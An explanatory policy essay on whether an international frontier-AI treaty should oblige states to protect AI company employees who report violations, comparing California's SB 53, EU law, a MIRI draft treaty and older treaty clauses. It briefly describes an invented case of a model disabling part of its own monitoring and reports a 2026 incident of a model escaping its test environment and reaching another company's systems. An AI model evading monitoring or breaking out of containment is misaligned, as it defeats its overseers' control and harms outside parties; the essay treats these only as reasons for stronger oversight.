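# Should an AI Treaty Require National Laws Protecting AI Company Employees Who Report Violations?

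## What anti-retaliation law does and why AI companies raised the question

Anti-retaliation law forbids employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing or danger. It is the core of whistleblower protection, and many countries have such laws, usually for particular subjects such as financial fraud, unsafe workplaces or public corruption. California and the European Union recently began protecting some of the people who report dangers or legal violations at companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several governments and the UN Secretary-General want international rules for frontier AI. If those rules ever take the form of a treaty, its drafters will have to decide whether every member state must protect employees who report that a company has broken them.

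A treaty binds the states that join it, but generally not companies. If governments agreed that nobody may train a model above a certain size without first notifying an inspectorate, each government would have to pass a national law, called an implementing statute, ordering the companies on its territory to give that notice. The companies would owe this duty to the state under the statute, not to the other states in the treaty. Their employees would be another step removed from the treaty, with an employment contract and whatever rights national law adds to it.

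A treaty body, such as a secretariat or inspectorate that the member states set up, deals with governments. It can ask a government for an explanation, and perhaps for an inspection, but it cannot normally order a company to rehire a dismissed engineer, pay lost wages or give up a confidentiality agreement. A national court or labour authority can do that if national law gives it a ground. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that accountability had to reach the companies building AI systems. For a dismissed engineer, that accountability would require a national statute.

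### A retaliation claim, step by step

Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, threats, lawsuits or other harm done to someone because that person made a report. Most of the difficulty lies in establishing that the report was the reason. Under at-will employment, the default rule in the United States, a company may dismiss an engineer without giving any reason, but anti-retaliation law forbids dismissing the engineer for making a protected disclosure. A report is a protected disclosure only if its content, its recipient and the reporter's beliefs meet the law's requirements.

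Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025), and it took effect in January 2026. The law both imposes publication and incident-reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and, in a separate chapter, protects safety staff at those companies from retaliation.

In an invented case, Lena works for a large AI developer in San Francisco, testing whether models can get around the controls placed on them. In March she finds signs in the logs that a model already in use inside the company has been switching off part of its own monitoring. The company then sends the state its regular summary of risks from internal use, which omits her finding. Lena objects to her manager, gets no reply, and in April writes to the California Attorney General. In May the company dismisses her, citing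 a restructuring.

She first has to show that she made a protected disclosure. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Both of Lena's reports went to someone on that list, which does not include newspapers. The statute covers reports of violations of its own transparency rules, one of which forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. (SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.) A summary that leaves out a serious finding may well violate that rule.

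Lena is protected if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a violation, even if the logs later prove faulty. European law has a similar standard, which AIWI, an organisation that advises AI insiders, describes as "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true at the time of reporting.

Lena must next show that her employer knew about her reports, because a manager who has never heard of a report cannot have punished anyone for it. SB 53 has no separate clause on this point, but the proof of cause depends on it. Her complaint to her manager shows that he knew about that report. Knowledge of her letter to the Attorney General is harder to prove. If the office kept her name confidential, that protected her in April, but it may hurt her case in court because the company can plausibly say it never knew about her letter.

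Harm is easy to show when a company dismisses someone, but less obvious when it moves them to a dull project, writes them a poor review or threatens to sue. AI companies also pay many staff partly in shares, which gives the companies another way to put pressure on them. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

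Lena must then connect the report to the dismissal, and the two sides will argue mostly about this because the company has a restructuring plan that includes her post. Under SB 53, she must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that her report was a contributing factor in the decision, even if it wasn't the main one. If she succeeds, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. A list of posts to cut would help the company a good deal if it dated from February, but not if it dated from May and had only one name on it.

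Real disputes look much like this. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger laws, say that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. That is a fair description of the problem whoever was right, because the company holds most of the documents that would settle the dispute.

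Under SB 53, Lena can ask a court for a temporary order, such as one that keeps her in her job while the case runs. The court must issue appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and in weighing a temporary order it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court may award her legal fees. She can also seek remedies under other California laws. Only the Attorney General can seek the statute's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which applies to failures to publish, to report or to follow the company's own safety framework. The penalty does not cover retaliation, so Lena has to bring her own case.

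No international body takes part in this process. If Lena had reported a breach of rules that implement an AI treaty, the process would have been the same, ending in the same court. Without a national statute, she would have information that a treaty body badly wants, but probably no claim against the company that dismissed her for passing it on.

### Why insiders matter for frontier AI

Analysts can estimate a data centre's computing power from satellite photographs of the cooling equipment on its roof. The photographs don't show what the company is training, what its safety tests found or whether a model has evaded its controls. Those facts are recorded in the company's own systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It named whistleblower protection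 as a key way to reduce that opacity, alongside outside evaluation and the publication of information. The California legislature expressed much the same view in the opening findings of SB 53.

The gap is widest for models that a company uses but does not release. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it makes a new model available to third parties. For internal use, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The company writes the summary, and the law exempts it from public-records requests. Officials have little to check it against unless someone who saw the underlying tests comes forward. A treaty that limited what companies may do with unreleased models would face the same difficulty, and the treaty body would have to deal with the company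 through a government.

During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether US law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body. Because the model reached another company's systems, somebody outside OpenAI had a chance of noticing. If it had escaped but stayed within OpenAI's own network, presumably only staff would have known.

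A treaty could also get information about violations from auditors, compulsory incident reports or monitoring of the chips themselves, which don't depend on one person's courage. Employees make mistakes, and many see only a small part of a project. But auditors and regulators work largely from what a company gives them, and an employee may be able to tell them what is missing. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is based on the same reasoning, that insiders can point to violations "which might otherwise go undetected".

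### The "Right to Warn" letter

AI company staff made this argument publicly before legislators acted on it. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

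The signatories wrote that AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the risks are. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society, so staff were among the few people able to hold them to account. But the signatories said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves, and that ordinary whistleblower laws focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories broke no law.

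They addressed their demands to the companies and asked for four commitments:

- to make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected
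- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last of these was the most contentious. The letter's signatories accepted that staff should go through an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed, but until then they wanted to keep the freedom to go to the public.

A treaty would weaken the second complaint. Once an implementing statute makes a dangerous practice an offence, an employee who reports it is reporting illegal activity, and a general whistleblower law may already apply. But this helps only with practices the treaty covers, and only where a general law exists. The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues describe private-sector protection there as a patchwork tied to specific kinds of wrongdoing, with state laws that mostly protect reports of legal violations.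 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

### The law and the talks in December 2026

SB 53 was the first of the two main working models to apply to frontier AI. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) presents the law's protections as a response to the concerns of staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The law partly addresses the second complaint by allowing a covered employee to report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule.

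The EU Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, covers many areas besides AI. It requires each member state to pass its own law meeting a common minimum standard, so it is the closest existing parallel to the treaty duty considered here. Since 2 August 2026, it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Before then, people who reported such breaches relied mainly on confidentiality, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

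No frontier AI treaty exists that could include such a duty. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. A week later the British government proposed a "Manchester Compact" for its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The four guardrails in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) include openness from developers about risks, quick reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts, but none mentions employees. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain also intends to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, so a British statute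 on the subject may have to wait for the talks.

Much depends on the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the British effort needs both countries on board. Their presidents met in Washington on 25 September 2026 but reached no binding agreement on AI. Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) reports that they agreed to a continuing dialogue and to discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. President Trump said he did not intend to change the regulation of advanced AI. Talks on the narrower subject of autonomous weapons also ended without a firm commitment in November, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

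If negotiators do get as far as a text, they could include a detailed duty specifying which reports and which workers every state must protect, through which authorities and with what burden of proof. Lena would then have roughly the same claim in Paris or Tokyo as in San Francisco. They could instead include a general duty, which could take a single sentence, obliging each state to protect people who report violations and leaving the rest to its legislature. Or they could leave out any such duty and cover only limits, inspections and reports between governments, in which case Lena's protection would depend on where she worked.

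## The case for a detailed and binding treaty duty

The fullest treaty text on protecting people who report violations comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. Its staff argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would probably cause human extinction if built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft agreement to stop anyone from building it. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold, and outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer. Clusters of more than 16 top-end AI chips would have to move into monitored facilities.

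A state that keeps to such a ban while a rival secretly breaks it may lose a great deal, so much of the draft concerns checking that other members comply. Scher and colleagues reason that states may be unable to spy on some places where a rival could build superintelligence, such as military facilities. People who work there would know about it, and some of them might fear what they were building. The draft is meant to make reporting safer for them, "shifting the personal incentives away from silence and toward disclosure". Scher and colleagues do not want to leave this to national law alone. They point out that under the existing nuclear safeguards, an informant whose government retaliates has only the protection that the same government's laws provide.

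### The MIRI draft, clause by clause

Article X of the draft covers information and inspections. Its second paragraph would protect anyone who, "in good faith", gives the coalition or a member state credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. The paragraph lists hidden chips, undeclared data centres, banned training or research, evasion of verification and false declarations. It also includes any other activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction, so a person could also report a danger that broke no rule.

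The MIRI draft protects employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with material information. It also protects family members and close associates who help with the report or are at risk because of it. SB 53 protects only safety staff. Lena would qualify under both texts, but an electrician who had wired a hidden server hall would qualify only under the MIRI draft.

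A whistleblower could report to any member state. Read literally, the draft would protect an engineer in San Francisco who told the Chinese government about an American company's secret training run, and an engineer in Hangzhou who told Washington about a Chinese one. This fits the purpose, because the rival government has the strongest interest in knowing about such a run. Both governments would probably also find this part the hardest to accept. Scher and colleagues see a related difficulty with paying whistleblowers, which might look like paying citizens to defect, and their text does not require it.

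States would have to "prohibit and prevent" retaliation. A state that passed a good statute but let companies ignore it would fail the duty to prevent. The forbidden acts include things an employer does, such as dismissal, demotion, blacklisting and loss of benefits. They also include cancelling a visa, bringing a criminal case, restricting someone's movement and imprisoning them, which mostly only a government can do. "Loss of benefits" would probably cover vested equity of the kind that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk when he left OpenAI.

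The draft would make any contractual term that purports to limit a protected disclosure "void and unenforceable", including nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements. Employees would not have to guess, before reporting, whether a court would enforce a particular agreement. However, the rule covers only contracts, so it would not override a law on state secrets, although prosecuting an employee under such a law for reporting might count as retaliation.

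The treaty body would run secure, confidential reporting channels that allow anonymous reports, and each state would set up national channels that connect with them. The draft does not specify whether a national office would have to forward every report. Governments and the treaty body could disclose a reporter's identity only when strictly necessary, and an unauthorised disclosure would breach the treaty. Another clause promises asylum and safe passage.

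The duty is binding because the draft says, "Mistreatment of whistleblowers constitutes a violation of this Agreement". The coalition's Executive Council would handle such a violation under the same provision as a secret training run. It could order extra monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range up to military strikes. The draft reserves protective actions for stopping the development of superintelligence, so a wrongful dismissal alone would not justify one. But a government that let its companies punish informants would have to answer for it to other governments, which a national statute cannot bring about.

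The paragraph is detailed but leaves out much of what decides a real claim, including the burden of proof, the time limit for bringing a case and the remedies for a person who lost a job. If Lena's employer blamed a restructuring, the court would have to use national law to decide who must prove what. The phrase "in good faith" also lets an employer argue about the reporter's motives, whereas the reasonable-belief standard requires only that there were grounds for the belief. Negotiators who wanted a fully detailed duty would have to fill these gaps, and SB 53 has wording for several of them.

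### The website version and an older, thinner clause

Another version of the article appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its protections are almost word for word the same, except that it uses "shall" throughout and refers to an agency called the ISIA instead of the paper's coalition and its technical body. The two versions differ more in what happens after a report. In the website version, a majority of the Executive Council can approve a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, while the version by Scher and colleagues requires consensus. The Council's initial members are the United States and China, so under the consensus rule either could block an inspection of its own territory, even if the whistleblower's information was good.

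The paper also has a paragraph, missing from the website, that requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives. This is hard to reconcile with the promise to protect identities. If a researcher in Shanghai reported a secret Chinese project under her own name, the technical body would have to pass her report to Beijing, even though another paragraph forbids it to reveal her name unless strictly necessary. Unless negotiators added an exception, she would be safe only if she reported anonymously.

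*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) had earlier proposed a much shorter duty, only one sentence long. Under that treaty, which would also ban AI systems above 10^24 operations, each state would undertake to establish "appropriate protections" for people who report unlawful or dangerous AI development to the state or to a trusted international entity. The treaty defines whistleblowers as only those who report to an international agency or to the state where the development takes place, so a report to a rival government would not qualify.

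Miotti's proposal covers reports on a broad range of practices, including those that are dangerous but lawful. Almost everything else depends on how each government interprets the word "appropriate". A government could protect permanent staff but not contractors, leave nondisclosure agreements enforceable, and still claim to have kept its promise. Other members could object, but the article on disputes provides only for consultation, negotiation and other peaceful means of settlement.

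A detailed duty has a practical advantage because other governments can check whether a member has complied. Under the MIRI text, another government could read a member's statute and see whether it covered contractors and voided nondisclosure agreements. Under Miotti's text, that government could only argue about what was appropriate.

MIRI does not expect states to sign its draft soon. Its *Summary* describes a gradual path that begins with joint commitments by the United States and China and domestic tracking of chips, moves on to tested limits on training, and ends with the full agreement. The early stages do not include whistleblower laws, which seems a missed opportunity, because a state could pass such a law without waiting for a rival or for new technology.

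### What insiders see that satellites and chip counts miss

AI research can leave very little physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. The MIRI draft's limit is 16, so clusters that small would fall outside its monitored facilities. Inspectors could count every chip in every registered data centre and still miss a team improving its training methods on one rack in an office, but the team's colleagues might well notice.

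Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned research. Scher ranks the methods for finding covert projects by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks, and puts whistleblowers first. In Scher's judgment, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find such projects, and whistleblower channels would be easy to set up and carry little risk of abuse.

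*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) shows that different violations would have different witnesses. Researchers and engineers could notice that a company had lied about how it trained a model. Builders, maintenance crews, security guards, chip and energy suppliers, and finance and procurement staff could all know about an undeclared data centre. This range of witnesses is a strong reason for the MIRI draft's wide personal scope. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a state can hide a data centre underground or under water. But hiding it tends to involve more people. For example, few companies have built data centres under water, and their employees could report the contract.

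The argument is strongest for secret projects. For companies that have declared themselves to inspectors, Scher thinks automated methods would work best, such as software that reviews a company's code and monitors how its models are used. Most of the people an implementing statute would protect work at such companies. They could still report that their employer had fooled the software, and Baker and colleagues count exposing such tricks among the main benefits of relying on people. But if a government runs a secret project itself, its own employment statute may do little to protect the people working on it.

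Whistleblower programmes also appeal to treaty designers because they need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates their feasibility as "High" and estimates that they would take less than a year to design and put in place. It rates tamper-proof monitoring devices fitted to AI chips as "Medium" and estimates that they would take two to five years.

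The rating supports less than it may seem to. "High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates. The rating does not measure effectiveness, though they say elsewhere that whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective. It also concerns a programme with secure channels and guarantees such as asylum. Getting dozens of legislatures to pass matching employment laws is a different task and could easily take longer than building the devices.

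### How likely it is that somebody reports

If insiders are likely to report a violation, governments and companies have less reason to attempt one. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) makes this argument for an international whistleblower programme, and Scher and colleagues also list deterrence as a benefit of their proposed treaty article. A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements from AI companies, gives a rough sense of the size of the effect.

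Suppose that n people know about a violation, and that each of them reports it with probability p, independently of the others. One person stays silent with probability 1 − p, and all n stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one report is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 50 people know a secret and each independently has a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If each has a 5% chance, it is about 92%. So a secret can be likely to come out even when nearly everyone who knows it would keep quiet. AI projects can involve far more than 50 people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, though a violation might involve only some of a project's contributors.

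A violator could make a report less likely by involving fewer people. At p = 2%, cutting the circle from 50 people to 10 would lower the chance of a report from 64% to 18%. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A government could restrict a project to a small group whom it had vetted and kept under surveillance. Normally that would slow the work down, but automation may prevent much of the delay. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. But Baker and colleagues say some people would probably still be involved, including executives and the staff who build and maintain data centres.

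The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which is unrealistic for employees of one company. They get the same warnings from the same lawyers, and they all saw what happened to the last person who spoke up. Suppose that half the time the climate is so bad that nobody dares to report, and the rest of the time each person reports with p = 4%. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 2%, but with 50 people the chance of at least one report falls from 64% to about 44%. That chance can never exceed 50%, however many people know the secret.

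When employees share the same fear, adding more of them barely raises the chance that someone will report a violation. Doubling the group from 50 to 100 raises it only from 44% to 49%. Keeping the group at 50 but cutting the time when everyone stays silent from a half to a quarter raises it from 44% to 65%. A well-publicised legal guarantee could therefore achieve more than a larger number of potential witnesses, if it reduces fear across a whole company at once. By the same logic, one prominent case in which the law did not protect an employee who reported a violation might silence everyone else.

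Whether these chances are high enough to deter cheating depends on the stakes. Suppose a violator who is caught loses whatever it gained by cheating and also incurs a penalty. At a 64% chance of exposure, a violator would lose on average by cheating once the penalty exceeds about 0.6 times the gain. At 44%, the penalty has to exceed about 1.3 times the gain. Penalties of that size are conceivable, at least for companies.

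Past secrets suggest much lower values of p. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models conspiracies with the same expression and estimates the chance per year that any one participant would reveal the secret, deliberately or by accident. The estimates range from about 4 in a million to about 2.5 in 10,000 and come from three secrets that did get out: mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated. Even at the top of that range, 50 people would have only about a 1.2% chance of producing a leak in a year, so a penalty would have to be about 80 times the gain to deter cheating.

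Grimes meant these figures as lower bounds and deliberately overstated how many people knew, for instance by counting all 30,000 NSA staff. For the FBI case, Grimes counted 500 people, although only 28 examiners did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Putting 28 into the same formula gives p of about 0.4% a year, or roughly a 20% chance of a leak among 50 people in a year. Grimes's model also assumes that leaks are independent events, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* repeats that assumption. For a single year, 2% to 5% therefore looks optimistic, unless legal protection or the danger itself makes AI staff much more willing to speak than the people in Grimes's cases were. Even after someone reports a violation, a person with the power to investigate still has to believe the report.

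### Whether companies would move work to escape the law

A common minimum level of protection might also stop companies from placing their most sensitive work in the countries that protect staff least. California can protect safety staff in San Francisco, but it has little power over how a foreign subsidiary treats its employees. If each country chose its own level, some might keep it low to attract AI companies.

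In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. To cover such cases, their research ban makes each state responsible for the activities on its own territory. A company organised this way could also choose which country's employment law would apply to the person who knew most.

There seems to be no documented case of an AI company choosing a location because the whistleblower law there was weak. Scher and colleagues' example is hypothetical, and they use it to justify bans on research, not protection for staff. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to show whether companies are moving safety work out of California.

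There are also reasons to doubt that many companies would relocate to avoid a whistleblower law. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them, and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. A company has to put its teams where such people are willing to live, and it also needs chips, electricity and investors. A whistleblower law is presumably a minor consideration compared with these needs for a company that does not expect to break the rules.

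The case for a common minimum holds even if no company deliberately moves work to a country with weaker protection. A company with offices in several countries may give a sensitive project to one of them for ordinary reasons, and the staff there will have whatever protection local law provides. A detailed treaty duty would close any gap in that protection, provided that the countries where AI companies employ people had joined. The duty would matter more if a company were planning a violation, because the company would then have a motive to choose the office where staff had the most to lose by reporting.

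## The case for leaving the content to each state

A detailed treaty duty would require every member's legislature to add the same rules to its own employment law, even though these laws developed separately. Nobody in the AI debate seems to have published a full argument for a general duty instead, or for no duty, although Miotti's one-sentence clause would in practice leave most decisions to governments. The clearest defence of national discretion concerns whistleblower law in general and comes from the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states.

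The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, called for a convention on whistleblowers in 2010, 2015 and 2019. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, never agreed. In an early reply, the Council of Europe put the question off until the Committee had decided on possible guidelines. In *Improving the protection of whistle-blowers all over Europe* (2020), the Committee repeated its 2016 refusal, reasoning that the subject was complex, that member states had adopted a range of solutions, and that negotiations would take a long time with an uncertain outcome. It preferred to encourage states to carry out the existing recommendations.

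The Committee did not object to protection itself, calling it an indicator of democracy. But the EU had adopted its binding Directive six months earlier, so more than half of the Council of Europe's members had just accepted detailed common rules. The EU has a legislature that can outvote a reluctant government and a court that can fine one, while a treaty conference normally has neither. The Committee's refusal is therefore better evidence that such a treaty is hard to negotiate than that states cannot accept common rules.

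### Why employment law resists a common text

An evaluation by the Council of Europe (2022) shows how much national solutions vary. The Netherlands has a separate whistleblowers' authority, which gives free advice and can investigate the report and any retaliation. Moldova divides the work between an anti-corruption centre, which receives reports, and an ombudsman, who handles complaints of retaliation. In Serbia, judges need special training before they may hear whistleblower cases. Public officials in Romania who believe a disciplinary meeting is retaliation may ask for journalists to attend. The Swedish constitution protects public servants who give information to the media, generally even when it is confidential.

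A treaty that prescribed one authority or one procedure would fit some national systems and disrupt others. The EU faced this problem when it set conditions for protecting people who go to the media, and it exempted national rules like Sweden's from those conditions.

A constitution can also limit what a government can promise. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *State of Implementation of the United Nations Convention against Corruption* (2019) describes one such case. The convention suggests video testimony as one way to protect witnesses, but one state explained that its constitution ruled this out by giving defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. The reviewers accepted this and still found that the state had taken appropriate measures. A claim like Lena's would seldom raise the same conflict, because nobody is on trial for a crime. It could arise if her report led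 to a manager's prosecution and she wanted to stay anonymous.

These examples support letting each state choose its courts, agencies and procedures more than they support letting it choose the outcome. Georgia, Lithuania, Moldova and Romania have separate legal systems, but all four told the Council of Europe that the employer bears the burden of proof in whistleblower cases. At-will employment is also less of an obstacle than it may look, since SB 53 left it in place and forbade only one reason for dismissal.

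A better argument for discretion is that a fixed text goes out of date.

In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights treated good faith as one of six criteria for protecting a whistleblower, and held that a personal grievance weakens the claim. Lawmakers later turned against the good faith test because it excluded people who had useful information but poor motives. The United Kingdom dropped good faith as a condition in 2013, though a tribunal can still cut compensation by up to 25% for bad faith. The Council of Europe left it out of its 2014 recommendation, and the EU Directive requires only reasonable grounds. All of these texts are easier to change than a treaty. The UN Convention against Corruption, adopted in 2003, still refers to good faith, as does the MIRI draft.

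The danger is smaller if a treaty sets only a minimum, because states may then give employees more protection than it requires. But a government that wants to keep an outdated test could defend it by citing the treaty.

### Whether general whistleblower laws are enough

The main argument for having no clause at all is that general whistleblower laws protect reports of wrongdoing in any field, so they may already cover breaches of a national law that implements the treaty.

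Major arms-control agreements don't address employees who report violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to ban chemical weapons for everyone on its territory, with criminal penalties, but it has no clause on people who report a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement and its additional protocol have none either. However, nuclear and chemical inspectors can measure material or take samples, so they depend less on insiders than inspectors of AI research would.

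It is also doubtful that enough states have a suitable general law. Robinson and Feinstein (2025), in *From Principle to Practice*, collected answers from 57 legal experts and civil society organisations about 48 countries. They found that 21 countries had a dedicated, comprehensive whistleblower law, 17 relied on provisions in other laws, and about 10 had limited or fragmented rules. Six protected only public-sector employees, which would exclude staff at private AI companies. The figures are rough, because the answers came from an open call and nobody verified them independently. They still suggest that fewer than half of these countries could rely on a general law.

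The United States has no such federal law. Lena could still use SB 53, but a colleague in a state without a similar law might have no claim.

### How an AI treaty lost its whistleblower clause

Governments tend to sign what they expect to be able to carry out, and negotiators have already dropped a whistleblower clause from one AI treaty. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, covers the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limits on frontier models. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) included an Article 19 on whistleblowers, in square brackets to show that the text was not settled. It would have required each party to take "appropriate measures" to protect people who report AI activities that could harm human rights, democracy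 or the rule of law. The final text (Council of Europe, 2024) has no such article.

In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) examined the text for the Parliamentary Assembly shortly before its adoption. By then, whistleblowers appeared only in the draft explanatory report, and Ævarsdóttir proposed restoring the whistleblower article. The Assembly asked for this in its opinion, according to DataGuidance, a regulatory news service, but the governments did not agree. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova concludes from the negotiation documents that the level of protection fell more generally during the talks.

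Ævarsdóttir does not explain who objected to the whistleblower article or why. The drafting group met behind closed doors, with only potential parties present. Ævarsdóttir accepts that the convention needed general wording to bring together states with different legal and political traditions, but Article 19 was already very general and still failed. Its failure counts against the assumption that a vague duty is a safe compromise, and gives some support to negotiators who would rather leave employee protections out than risk the rest of a treaty.

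The article would have done little for staff at frontier AI companies even if it had stayed in the convention. Each party can choose how to address the risks from private companies, and parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. The convention also excludes most research on systems not yet available for use.

For a frontier AI treaty, whether a few particular governments joined would matter far more than the total number of members. If a detailed clause on employees kept the United States or China out, protection in fifty other countries would not make up for their absence. But the treaties that MIRI and Miotti propose would require both governments to stop some of their most valuable research, and MIRI's would also require them to admit foreign inspectors. A government willing to accept those terms would probably not reject the treaty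 over the burden of proof in employment cases. The argument that states will refuse a detailed clause is stronger for a modest treaty, such as one that requires only incident reports.

### How existing treaties word the duty

Article 33 of the UN Convention against Corruption has the weakest wording of the binding clauses. U4's *What is the UNCAC?* explains that the convention says states "shall" do some things and "shall consider" others, while some provisions are optional. Gallo adds that several articles apply only so far as a state's constitution or basic legal principles allow. Under Article 33, which UNODC quotes in full, states "shall consider" protection against "any unjustified treatment" for anyone who reports corruption offences to the competent authorities in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A government can therefore comply by considering such a law and then rejecting it.

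The UNCAC Coalition (2013), a network of civil society groups, lists other articles in the convention on reports by public officials, anonymous reports and the protection of witnesses. None of them would give a dismissed employee a claim like Lena's.

Article 9 of the Council of Europe's 1999 Civil Law Convention on Corruption goes further by requiring each party to provide, not just consider, appropriate protection in its national law against unjustified sanctions for employees who report suspected corruption in good faith and on reasonable grounds. But the word "appropriate" leaves the same room for interpretation as it does in Miotti's proposal.

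Article 5 of the 1982 International Labour Organization Convention 158 bars employers from treating a worker's complaint about an alleged breach of the law as a valid reason for dismissal. It does not cover demotion or reassignment to dull projects, and neither the United States nor China has ratified the convention. Ratification would be difficult for the United States because another article requires a valid reason for every dismissal, which is incompatible with at-will employment. The convention is the best treaty example in support of leaving the content to each state, because it tied a modest rule on retaliation to a much larger change in employment law.

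The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives the public rights to environmental information, participation and access to justice. Its Article 3(8) requires states to ensure that people who use these rights are not punished, persecuted or harassed. States must achieve this result, so passing a law is not enough if officials go on harassing people. In 2021 the parties created a special rapporteur on environmental defenders, who can respond quickly to individual complaints. The clause is not an employment rule, but employees can benefit from it when they use those rights.

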